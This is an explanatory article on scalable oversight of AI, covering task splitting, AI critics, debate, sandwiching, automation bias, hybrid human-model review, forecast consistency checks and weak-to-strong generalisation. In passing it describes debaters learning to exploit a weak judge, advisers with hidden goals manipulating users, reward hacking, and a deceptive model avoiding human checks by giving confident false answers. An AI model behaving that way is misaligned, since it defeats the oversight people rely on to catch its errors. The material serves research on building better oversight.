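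Splitting a judgement may not make a decision to accept or reject a solution more accurate, even if each part is much easier to judge. If half of arguments like the 20-step one above are sound and half contain one fault, and one evaluator checks each step with 95% accuracy, the verdict on the whole argument is right 67% of the time. Someone who could judge the whole argument with 70% accuracy would do better without splitting it. With three independent evaluators per step, accuracy rises to 93%. Whether splitting helps therefore depends on how much easier the parts are, how many there are, and whether evaluators make the same mistakes.

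Experts agreed more often when judging single criteria in Scale AI's benchmark than when judging whole pieces of work in GDPval. This fits the idea that parts are easier to judge, but the two benchmarks used different tasks and different types of grades.

Shi and colleagues ran a more direct test with recent models. They collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe or a model was being deceptive. In one condition, Gemini divided each question into sub-tasks and filled in the answers it was confident about. People could edit these answers and had to supply the rest. Gemini then either divided the task further or combined the answers for people to review. The majority answer of three people was right 64.5% of the time with this help and 62.5% without it.

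People's accuracy rose slightly overall but fell where their judgement mattered most, on questions that Gemini got wrong when working alone. Their accuracy on those questions fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, while it rose by 11.5 points on questions Gemini got right. Cases in which people were right and Gemini was wrong fell from about 13% to 8% of all questions. With detailed plans for unsafe actions, people's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 84.9%.

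Shi and colleagues didn't design the comparison to establish cause and effect, and the results varied a lot between tasks, with accuracy rising by more than 30 points on questions about bias. One plausible reason people caught fewer of the model's errors is that they mostly reviewed a single answer the model had already supplied. On a set of questions about different cultures, Gemini had filled in 96% of the sub-tasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none for the person to answer. In the Habakkuk example, judges instead choose between opposing answers at every step.

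## Do AI critics and debates help people judge correctly?

A model can also help an evaluator by acting as a *critic* that points out flaws in a solution, or two models can defend opposite answers in a *debate*. Both methods depend on people recognising flaws when shown them, even flaws they would never have found themselves.

### Testing an aid on people who don't know the answer

Researchers test aids such as AI critics and debates on questions that experts can answer and the evaluator can't, as Bowkis and colleagues suggest. Ajeya Cotra proposed a form of this test called *sandwiching* in 2021, in which the model answers the questions better than the non-experts it helps but not as well as the experts. In an early test by Bowman and colleagues in 2022, people working with a model did better than people alone or the model alone.

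Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the data from this test and suggest a simple explanation for much of the gain on factual questions. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each question has four options, a person knows 40% of the answers, and the model is right 70% of the time whether or not the person knows the answer. The person alone would score 55%, including lucky guesses. Together, they would score

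$$0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.7 = 0.82$$

A person working with an AI model can judge more accurately than either does alone, even if the person catches mistakes only on questions they could already answer. This gain disappears once the model knows everything the person knows.

In the 2022 data, participants who answered a factual question correctly took an average of 4.5 conversation turns, compared with 5.6 for those who got it wrong. This fits the explanation, but people may also have talked longer about harder questions. The explanation doesn't cover the other half of the test, which asked about stories too long to read in the time allowed.

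Other experiments hide a text from the judge but not from the models, as Ought did with film reviews. A debater can then settle a question by quoting the right sentence, but a patient who knows nothing about eye surgery may not understand the decisive sentence in a surgical journal. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note that debate's advantage shrinks when judges can see the text, which suggests that some of the benefit comes from finding evidence rather than judging it better.

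These substitutes also lack the incentives of a model that has learned to mislead people. Researchers usually tell a model which wrong answer to defend, and a model trained to be truthful may defend it badly. The questions all have known answers, so the tests can't show whether an aid works on questions where experts disagree.

How much an aid appears to help also depends on the baseline. In *consultancy*, a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge may ask questions. If researchers assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time, a judge who always agrees will be right 50% of the time. If the adviser chooses its own answer and is right 75% of the time, so is that judge. Judges using an aid could therefore be more accurate than judges with the first adviser, but no more accurate than judges with the second. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight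 method gave human judges an advantage over hearing from a leading model that chose its own answer.

### Critics and false alarms

Developers can train a critic with RLHF by having people compare its critiques as they would compare solutions. Developers often insert mistakes into correct work, then have people prefer critiques that identify the inserted mistake and don't invent others. Without a known mistake to check against, people may reward a critique because it sounds damning.

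By 2024, AI critics had helped people find flaws in summaries and code written by models, but Elasky and colleagues point out that the critics also reported problems that didn't exist. Larger models were better critics, but flaws in their own work were harder to find. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes the results for CriticGPT, OpenAI's critic for code, as mixed. CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone.

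False alarms can outnumber real flaws when most solutions are sound. Suppose a critic checks 1,000 programs, 50 of which have a serious flaw. If the critic finds 80% of the flaws and wrongly flags 10% of the sound programs, it will issue 135 warnings, of which only 40 are correct. An evaluator who trusts every warning will reject 95 sound programs, but so many false alarms may also lead evaluators to dismiss the correct warnings.

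*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains five datasets for measuring how well models find mistakes in long solutions. The subjects include medicine, science, mathematics, programming, law and Lojban, an invented language with strict logical rules. Experts either confirmed that a solution was correct or recorded what was wrong with it. The paper scored models on whether they recognised flawed solutions and whether they named the same flaw as the expert. Another model decided whether the two descriptions of the flaw matched. The table compares the best model on each task with human experts.

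| Task | Recognising flawed work (F1): model / expert | Naming the flaw: model / expert |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 0.94 / 0.55 | 80% / 34% |
| Arguments about whether code is correct | 0.97 / 0.89 | 77% / 60% |
| Arguments that reach the right verdict on code for the wrong reason | Not measured | 40% / 26% |
| Surgery, sentence by sentence | 0.94 / 0.94 | 82% / 85% |
| Lojban, sentence by sentence | 0.90 / 0.92 | 87% / 87% |

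The first row may understate what doctors can do, because the medical expert was a single clinician, while the surgery figures come from a majority vote of three. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may score higher.

The F1 score combines missed flaws and false alarms. If S is the number of sound solutions the critic approves, M the number of flaws it misses and A the number of false alarms, then

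$$F_1 = \frac{2S}{2S + M + A}$$

Critics that make different kinds of errors can get the same score. On 100 sound and 100 flawed solutions, a critic that misses 26 flaws and raises 5 false alarms scores 0.86. A critic that misses 6 flaws and raises 20 false alarms also scores 0.86. The second is better for checking drug doses, and the first is better for sorting restaurant recommendations.

Naming the right flaw matters because an evaluator will probably check the critic's reason. If a critic rejects a bad program for a fault the program doesn't have, the evaluator may find that the complaint is false and accept the program. Models and experts both did worst on arguments that reached the right verdict through faulty reasoning, where checking the conclusion would not reveal the error.

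Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic improves another model's verdicts. One model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with its solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this with a judge that saw only the output of the model that wrote the solution. In three of five combinations of models, the critic reduced the judge's false positive rate by 7 to 10 percentage points without making it reject many more correct solutions. In the other two, the critic made no measurable difference.

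The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections. In the two failures, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking after seeing a critique. Letting the two sides reply to each other had no measurable benefit beyond the first critique. Five combinations are too few to establish a general rule. Objections to a program are also much easier to check than objections to medical advice.

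### How debate could extend a judge's reach

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI systems. In the basic version:

1. Two models receive a question and defend different answers.
2. They take turns making short statements, and each can respond to the other.
3. A judge reads the exchange and chooses a winner.
4. Training rewards the winner and penalises the loser.

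As in the Habakkuk example, the judge doesn't need to examine everything relevant to the question. Factored evaluation may explore many branches of an argument, while debate follows only the one the debaters disagree about.

The theory makes this precise by treating a question as a game. Suppose we want to know whether the first player in a board game can force a win within n moves. If x₁ to xₙ are the moves and φ is true when the first player has won, the question is whether

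$$\exists x_1\, \forall x_2\, \exists x_3 \cdots \forall x_n : \varphi(x_1, \ldots, x_n)$$

Suppose a judge wants to know whether the first player in a game can force a win. This means there is a first move such that, for every reply, there is another move, and so on, that leads to a win. With ten choices at each of 40 moves, there are 10^40 possible games, too many for a single adviser to list a reply to each. But if one debater plays for "yes" and the other for "no", the judge only has to check who won one game. If both play perfectly, the "yes" debater wins exactly when the first player can force a win, so the result answers the question.

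This game represents PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, though it may need an astronomical amount of time. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) explains that early work assumed an AI that could solve PSPACE problems and a person who could solve only those in P, the class that a computer can solve reasonably quickly. Researchers believe that P is much smaller than PSPACE, but nobody has proved it.

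The result requires debaters that play perfectly and a judge who always gets the last step right. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* argues that the theory ignores how a model would learn the right answers. A rule that rewards perfect play doesn't ensure that training will produce it. The questions people most want help with also may not have an exact winning condition; for example, no final step in a debate settles how much a patient should mind wearing glasses.

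### Arguments too large to refute

An honest debater may be able to tell that a conclusion is false but not show why. Suppose its opponent presents a 1,000-step calculation with one error, and neither model can redo the work needed to find it. If the honest debater has to challenge one step and picks at random, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the step with the error. Questioning the opponent won't help if the opponent can't locate the error either. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments* problem.

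Elasky and colleagues describe two theoretical responses by Brown-Cohen and colleagues. *Doubly-efficient debate*, from 2023, is designed so that an honest debater needs only a practical amount of computation and a dishonest one gains no advantage from using far more. *Prover-estimator debate*, from 2025, deals with obfuscated arguments more directly. A model called the prover divides its argument into smaller claims, and a second model, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true. If the prover challenges an estimate, the debate continues on that claim.

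The estimator doesn't have to find the false claim, because it can spread its doubt over all of them. If an argument needs 100 independent claims and the estimator gives each a probability of 99%, the chance that they are all true is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

To defend the argument, the prover has to identify a wrong estimate, which is hard if it doesn't know where the flaw is either.

The guarantee holds only if tiny changes in the estimates don't change the conclusion. This is difficult to achieve with a long chain of necessary claims. Raising each estimate in this example from 99% to 99.9% raises the probability that the whole argument is correct from 37% to 90%, and few judges could tell whether a claim deserves 99% or 99.9%.

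### What happened when people judged debates

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises early experiments on debate, which gave mixed results. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer questions about stories they couldn't read in full. In 2023, debate did better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judges. In 2024, stronger debaters helped weaker judges in this setting, but when nothing was hidden, judges did not consistently do better with debate than alone.

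In these comparisons, the single adviser often had to defend a wrong answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) adds that human advisers caused many of the judges' errors by obscuring the relevant evidence. An opponent in a debate could have pointed out that evidence.

Carro and colleagues tested debate without a hidden text. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of normal biological molecules). Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, with three turns each of at most 100 words. The five experiments had 507 participants, and judges chose a statement before and after reading. The table also includes two of the models they tested as judges.

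| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| People, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| People, debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |

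Debate clearly corrected some people's beliefs, but it didn't make them reliable judges. Each experiment had about 100 participants on average, so the 57.6% accuracy has a margin of error of about 10 points and may be no better than chance. The judges of debates also started below 50%, partly because the researchers had balanced the groups to include many people with false beliefs about the topic. After reading the debates, they were 9 points more accurate than people who heard from one adviser, but with groups this small the difference could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues say the benefit transferred to related questions, but a p-value of 1.0 provides no evidence for this.

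When panels of similar models discussed debates, a model that alone had the right answer abandoned it more often than a model that alone had the wrong answer corrected it. This was true even when the model with the right answer had started out more confident. The opposite happened in panels of different models, which is another reason to combine different kinds of evaluator.

A longer exchange may matter more when people can question the debaters. In *Confirmation bias*, a 2025 version of their study, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues had 192 people discuss difficult questions with a model that was right 75% of the time. Showing people the model's arguments for both answers first made them more accurate when the model was wrong. Overall, people who saw these arguments answered 73% of questions correctly, compared with 69% for those who didn't, but this difference wasn't reliable, and neither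 group was more accurate than the model alone.

Most of these experiments test debate as an aid to reading, although its inventors meant it for training models. Training could make an honest debater better at exposing mistakes or a dishonest one better at fooling the judge. Carro and colleagues mention recent work in which training against a weak model judge improved mathematical answers but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge. In another experiment from 2026, debate training reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. Both experiments used model judges, so neither shows what human judges would reward.

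A judge might also do better if the models tried to settle their disagreement together. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tests a method based on mediation and reports that it significantly outperforms standard debate when judges are weak. The tests don't cover models that are trying to mislead, and the paper considers both methods similarly vulnerable to such models.

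### Deferring to a model that is usually right

*Automation bias* is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and pay too little attention to evidence against it. *Confirmation bias* is the more general tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. An evaluator who knows that a model is usually right may have both.

In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban. Participants first judged how likely each of two answers was to be correct. They then saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that the model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". Half also received questions that GPT-4 had written to guide their checking. Everyone spent about 20 minutes per question researching online before giving a final judgement.

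People with the guidance got 73% of the questions right, and people without it got 74%. GPT-4 itself was right 75% of the time, so someone who did no research and always agreed with it would have scored at least as well. Participants responded less strongly to the model's wrong answers than to its right ones, but their confidence in the wrong answers still rose during the research.

Participants often explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model. This is some evidence in its favour. If an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and a search would expose a wrong answer 30% of the time and never contradict a right one, then finding nothing should raise the probability to

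$$\frac{0.75}{0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.7} \approx 0.81$$

But finding no contradiction should hardly change a searcher's confidence if they don't know enough to recognise one. The guidance might have helped, but experts thought only 39% of GPT-4's suggested questions would lead a non-expert towards the mistakes in its wrong answers. An evaluator who asks a model how to check its work needs some other reason to believe the check would reveal a mistake.

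A meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, summarised by Recchia and colleagues, found that people and AI together did significantly worse on average than whichever was better alone. It covered 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023, although those from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction. Combining people and AI tended to make decisions less accurate but improve content creation. The combination usually beat both when people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

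This suggests that a weaker judge who hears good arguments from a stronger model may still reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. People can improve on the model's accuracy only if they change its answers when it is wrong. High average accuracy also doesn't guarantee good oversight, because a judge who almost always agrees with an accurate model will usually be right but won't catch the model's mistakes.

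### Judges who hear persuasive arguments

People are worse at resisting a persuasive model than they may expect. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., preprint first released in June 2026) compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, researched them in advance and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. In text conversations about UK policies, the AI systems moved people's agreement by about 12.9 points on a 100-point scale, while the debaters moved it by 8.3.

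The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they write. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost immediately, while the human debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and length, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching.

Across groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners hardly noticed false claims. There was a correlation of only 0.05 between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and the listener's feeling that it had lied or made things up. A judge's impression that a debater is honest is therefore poor evidence of its honesty.

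The experiment measured opinions about policy, which have no reference answer, so it doesn't show that judges of factual questions would become less accurate. A debate also has an opponent who can answer false claims. But if refuting a claim takes twice as many words as making it, a debater with the same word limit can answer at most half of what the other side says. Short turns, like the 100 words Carro and colleagues allowed, give a judge fewer claims to follow but leave less room to explain a subtle mistake.

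When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, most of the persuasion had worn off, and the AI systems' effect had fallen to 1.9 points. This fading matters less for evaluators, who usually record their verdict right after reading the arguments.

Another model can warn people while they are being persuaded. In *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), 120 people made decisions such as whom to hire or where to invest, with advice from a model. Some advisers had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund with high fees, and people made the decision that served that goal 65.4% of the time. When a weaker model read the conversation and privately warned the user about manipulation, the figure fell to 30.4%.

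The warnings also made people more suspicious of honest advisers, whose success rate fell by 8.6 points. If p is the share of advisers with a hidden goal, and a bad decision prevented is worth as much as a good one lost, the warnings help when

$$35.0\,p > 8.6\,(1-p)$$

This means more than about 20% of advisers would need to have a hidden goal. If manipulation does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold falls to about 2.4%. The 8.6 points may overstate the harm of false alarms, because some users who refused to give an honest adviser access to a folder offered it the specific files it needed instead.

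### Giving people the cases a model is unsure about

People and models can judge different cases. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish *rater assistance*, in which a model helps a person judge, from *hybridisation*, which combines judgements that people and models make separately. One way to hybridise is to accept the model's verdict when its confidence is high and have people judge the remaining cases.

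Jain and colleagues tested both on 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models, which evaluators had to classify as accurate or inaccurate. A fact-checking model searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its verdict was the most common judgment, and its confidence was the share of valid attempts that agreed with that verdict. People instead judged the 280 sentences for which this share was 62% or less.

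| Method | Accuracy on all sentences |
|---|---|
| Majority vote of people | 80.6% |
| Model alone | 87.7% |
| Model, with people judging its low-confidence cases | 89.3% |
| Same, with people seeing evidence the model had found | 91.3% |

People were less accurate than the model overall but more accurate on the cases it was unsure about, at 71.3% compared with 60.5%. The improvement from sending those cases to people is

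$$\frac{280}{1918} \times (71.3 - 60.5) \approx 1.6 \text{ points}$$

The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it worked well on these sentences, so the gain on new ones might be slightly smaller.

Showing people the model's search results and quotations made them more accurate when the model was right and didn't hurt when it was wrong. Adding its reasoning and verdict helped more when the model was right, but made people significantly less accurate when it was wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) had warned that a person given an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to it. Showing a case for each verdict, as in a one-turn debate, avoided the loss of accuracy but didn't improve it.

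The best form of help changed as people gained practice. By a later round, their individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence from the model no longer improved their judgements of difficult sentences, and seeing its full reasoning, verdict and confidence made those judgements worse. Developers would therefore have to keep testing an aid after evaluators start using it.

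Hybridisation can't catch mistakes that the model makes confidently. The fact-checking model got about 236 sentences wrong, but the 280 sentences that people checked included only about 111 of these, so people never saw the other 125. A model that had learned to mislead evaluators could avoid human checks entirely by giving false answers consistently.

The better a model's confidence identifies its mistakes, the fewer cases people have to review. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on questions about patients' medical records, with clinicians taking over uncertain cases. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%. For 76% reliability with help, clinicians had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, or 96 fewer per 1,000.

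If models become more accurate than people on every kind of factual question, this method will leave people with nothing to judge. Bridgers and colleagues argue that developers would still need people's judgement about values, because an action that no person would endorse can't be in line with human values. A commenter replied that a sufficiently capable AI could predict what a human committee would decide, so the committee wouldn't need to meet. The team answered that people would still have to check whether the predictions were accurate.

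## What can be checked when nobody knows the right answer?

Researchers could tell whether critics and debates helped people because they already had the right answers to the test questions, called *gold labels*. Nobody has a gold label for next year's election or an unsolved problem in mathematics. An evaluator can still look for other evidence, such as whether a system's answers contradict each other or whether a solution helps with related problems.

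### Forecasts that contradict each other

A forecast can't be scored until the outcome is known. But forecasts of related events must follow the rules of probability, and anyone can check immediately whether they do. The evaluator writes several logically related questions, asks the system each one separately, and compares the answers.

Suppose a model forecasts a patient's problems after laser eye surgery. It gives dry eyes (A) a probability of 60%, glare at night (B) 30%, and at least one of the two 50%. Probabilities have to satisfy

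$$\max(P(A), P(B)) \le P(A \text{ or } B) \le \min(1,\, P(A) + P(B))$$

so the last figure should be between 60% and 90%. To see that no true probabilities fit, divide "A or B" into the cases with dry eyes and the cases with glare alone:

$$0.50 = 0.60 + P(\text{B without A})$$

Glare alone would need a probability of −10%, which is impossible. Either the 60% or the 50% must be wrong, but the check doesn't show which. Changing both to 55% removes the contradiction, but if 60% was right for dry eyes, it also replaces a correct forecast with a wrong one.

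*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures a contradiction by the profit someone could make from it. In a simple version, the model trades tickets that pay $1 if an event happens, at prices equal to its own probabilities. A gambler sells the model a ticket on "dry eyes" for 60 cents and buys one on "dry eyes or glare" for 50 cents, which guarantees a profit of at least 10 cents. If the patient gets dry eyes, the two payouts cancel out. If the patient gets only glare, the gambler collects another dollar.

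Paleka and colleagues tested models from 2024 against ten such rules. Under one rule, the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. On more than half of the questions, OpenAI's o1-mini broke this rule at least as badly as a forecaster who gives the two sides in an election a 50% and a 60% chance of winning.

Later results depend on the test. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models did very well on two checks, one of which tested whether they rated bitcoin no more likely to pass $220,000 than $200,000. But in *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) found that Qwen3.8-27B, with its reasoning switched off, answered "no" to both a statement and its opposite in 196 of 480 pairs. They had taken its probabilities from the first word of its reply. The sum of the two probabilities differed from 100% by an average of 29 points, compared with 12 when the model wrote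 its probabilities out. A failed check may therefore partly reflect how researchers obtained the forecast.

The check also works only if the questions are related in the way the evaluator thinks they are. If one question about a merger has a deadline in June and the other in December, different answers may be consistent.

### Consistent forecasts can still be wrong

Probabilities can be consistent with each other and still be wrong. A model that gives a 5% chance of dry eyes, a 3% chance of glare and a 7% chance of either problem is consistent, even if most patients get dry eyes. A model that gives 50% for every question and its opposite also passes the check that the two add up to 100%. Li and colleagues used questions with three possible labels, so a system that always gave each label one-third and its opposite two-thirds would have passed all their checks without reading anything.

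Consistency may still be a useful sign of accuracy. Among the forecasters that Paleka and colleagues tested, the overall correlation between consistency and accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure. The correlation was much weaker for the rule about opposites, and on one set of questions it was negative. Better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which probably explains part of the overall correlation. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to make them consistent, its accuracy did not reliably improve.

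There is newer evidence from Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. They had GPT-5.1 search the web and forecast the answers to 1,587 questions, then compared ways of removing the contradictions. They measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

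Here p is the forecast, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. GPT-5.1 scored about 0.152 before any changes.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in failures to add up to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Move forecasts to the nearest consistent values | −2.8% | −100% |
| Ask GPT-5.1 to make them consistent | +4.0% | −100% |
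| Train a second model to revise them | −9.3% | −86% |
| Same, without rewarding consistency | −9.7% | −52% |
| Same, without showing GPT-5.1's reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |

The first two methods removed every contradiction that Yuan and colleagues measured, but one made the forecasts slightly more accurate and the other made them less accurate. The second model did better. It read GPT-5.1's reasoning on a group of related questions and had learned from past questions with known outcomes. Its accuracy hardly changed when training stopped rewarding consistency, but most of the improvement disappeared without GPT-5.1's reasoning. The improvement therefore seems to have come mostly from better use of evidence, not from consistency alone.

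If two forecasts contradict each other, at least one is wrong, so consistency checks are good for finding forecasts that need another look. They are riskier as a training target, because a model can learn to give consistent answers without learning anything about the world.

### Solutions that help with other problems

Mathematicians sometimes judge an unproved claim by what it leads to. Son, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, apply this idea to solutions written by AI. Their method works as follows:

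1. An expert writes related problems with known answers, which should be easy for anyone who understands the original problem.
2. A model receives the original problem, one candidate solution to it and one of the related problems.
3. The model tries to solve the related problem many times, and a program checks its final answers.
4. The candidate's score is the share of these attempts that succeed.

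With m related problems and T attempts at each, the score of candidate C is

$$U(C) = \frac{1}{mT}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T} v_{jt}$$

where v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model solves 40 of 64 related attempts after reading one candidate and 12 of 64 after reading another, the scores are 0.63 and 0.19. The first candidate is then more likely to be correct, assuming that correct solutions teach a method that works elsewhere and wrong ones don't.

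One wrong solution in the paper correctly reduces an algebra problem to counting certain sets, but then treats those sets as a different kind of object and gets 170 instead of 11,504. A related problem requires the same count in another structure, so a model that copies the mistake will probably get that problem wrong too.

Mathematicians wrote 192 research-level problems for the test, 70 originals and 122 related variants. Thirty-eight of the originals were too hard for any of the leading models that Son and colleagues tried. Each original came with ten candidate solutions, one by an expert and nine by AI models, and half of the ten were correct.

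For the main comparison, the same model read each candidate and graded it out of ten. Both methods used 64 runs. The table shows how often the highest-scoring candidate was correct, and how often a randomly chosen correct candidate scored above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give about 50% on either measure.

| Model | Top candidate correct: grading / usefulness | Correct scored above wrong: grading / usefulness |
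|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 67.2% / 76.3% | 71.4% / 79.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 72.1% / 74.6% | 69.0% / 79.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 62.6% / 73.4% | 69.5% / 71.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 61.3% / 75.8% | 65.8% / 76.2% |

Reward models did worse. The best of the four ranked a correct solution above a wrong one 67.9% of the time, and the worst did so only 20.8% of the time. However, two of them, including the worst, scored each candidate only once.

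The usefulness score was much fairer to human experts, who often write short solutions that leave out routine steps. When GPT-OSS-120B graded the candidates directly, it scored the expert's solution above the average wrong one on only 49% of problems, compared with 83% for the usefulness score. Son and colleagues think direct grading gives too much credit for length and familiar formatting, as Compar:IA's voters may also do.

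Of 112 wrong solutions that got above-average grades but below-average usefulness scores, about 71% were missing steps that a reader would need, and 69% contained invalid reasoning. A solution with a missing step may look convincing, but it gives a model little to use on the next problem.

### When usefulness is misleading

The related problems must be neither too easy nor too hard. If the model can solve them without help, a wrong candidate will score as well as a correct one, and if they are too hard, every candidate will score zero. On a set of easier competition problems, direct grading chose a correct solution 93.5% of the time, while scoring by usefulness did so 85.6% of the time.

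The score can also miss an error that affects only the original problem. A solution with the right method and an arithmetic slip in its last line may still be very helpful for solving other problems. A correct solution may score low if it depends on a trick that works only once. In the tests, between 8% and 14% of wrong solutions scored above the average for their problem. For Qwen3-235B, combining usefulness with direct grading predicted correctness better than usefulness alone (about 80% compared with 73%), but it made little difference for the other three models.

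Writing related problems is expensive. Son and colleagues paid about $600 for each original problem with its variants and solutions. They also tried variants from earlier papers or Gemini 3 Pro, keeping those on which three models agreed on the answer. Selecting by usefulness score gave a correct candidate in 79% and 72% of these cases, compared with 43% and 45% for direct grading. However, AI models also judged which candidates were correct, so a mistake they all shared could have counted as a success.

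Mathematics has many related problems with exact answers. Such problems would be harder to find for advice about one patient's eyes. In mathematics, a formal checker could remove the need for related problems, but only if someone has written the solution in the checker's language.

### Specialists who can only rule answers out

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* estimates accuracy using specialists who can only rule answers out, and its formula depends on how the evaluator chooses those specialists.

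Suppose each patient has exactly one of four kinds of illness, affecting the heart, lungs, nerves or digestion. For each patient, the evaluator picks one of four specialists at random and asks whether the illness belongs to their field. If the specialist says yes, the evaluator knows which kind of illness it is, and otherwise can rule out one of the four.

Consider only the cases where the specialist says "no", and let A be the system's accuracy. If the specialists make no mistakes, they never rule out a correct answer. If the system's answer is wrong, it is one of three wrong options, and each is equally likely to be the one ruled out. This is where the formula comes from. With four options, the share of cases in which the specialist rules out the system's answer is

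$$c = \frac{1-A}{3}, \quad \text{so} \quad A = 1 - 3c$$

With 1,600 patients, the specialist will say "yes" to about 400 and "no" to about 1,200. If 120 of the 1,200 "no" answers rule out the system's answer, c is 10% and the system's accuracy is about 70%. The accuracy is lower than 90% because most of the system's wrong answers were not ruled out.

The estimate is less precise than one from full answers because any random error in c is multiplied by 3, which multiplies the variance by 9:

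$$\text{Var}(\hat{A}) = \frac{9\,c(1-c)}{n} = \frac{(A+2)(1-A)}{n}$$

For 1,200 cases and an accuracy of 70%, this gives a margin of error of about 5.1 points, compared with 2.6 if the evaluator had all the correct answers. To match the precision of full answers, the evaluator needs about 3.9 times as many cases. With K options, the number is

$$1 + \frac{K-2}{A}$$

times as many, or about 12 times for ten options. But the evaluator also has the 400 "yes" answers, which alone have a margin of 4.5 points. Combining the two estimates, with more weight on the more precise one, reduces the margin to about 3.4 points.

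The specialists' errors matter more than this suggests. If 2% of the options they rule out are correct, a perfect system will seem to be right only 94% of the time. Errors that the system shares with the specialists can instead make it look better than it is. Suppose a heart specialist wrongly rules out an unusual heart disease, and the system also misses it and blames the lungs. The specialist's error then counts in the system's favour, although a correct answer would have exposed the system's mistake.

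The paper tests the method on medical and financial questions. It also uses the accuracy estimate as a fitness function in a search for better agent designs, and the search improved the agents' performance. The estimate for the winning design is likely to be too high, so a developer should check it on new cases.

### Learning from weaker supervisors

Developers could train a model on imperfect judgements instead of finding better evidence about each answer, and hope that the model becomes better than the people who made the judgements. *Weak-to-strong generalisation* is when a strong model does better than the weaker supervisor whose labels it was trained on. This is possible because the strong model may already know how to do the task and only need the labels to show it what the task is.

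Suppose a supervisor labels yes-or-no questions and gets 30% wrong. If the errors are random, the correct answer is still the most likely label for every question, so a student model trained on these labels could be right every time by learning to give the most likely one. But if the 30% are all the questions on one recognisable topic, a student that predicts the labels perfectly will copy the errors and be right only 70% of the time. People's mistakes often have a pattern, such as trusting confident answers, so a student may learn some of them.

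Researchers usually test this with a small model as the supervisor. Like sandwiching, the test uses questions with known answers so that researchers can measure the result. The usual measure is *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}{\text{strong model's accuracy with correct labels} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}$$

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75%, and the same strong model 90% after training on correct labels, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A score of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it does as well as it would after training on correct labels. The measure is unstable when the gap between the supervisor and the strong model trained on correct labels is small. If the supervisor were right 88% of the time, a one-point change in the student's accuracy would change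 the PGR by 0.5.

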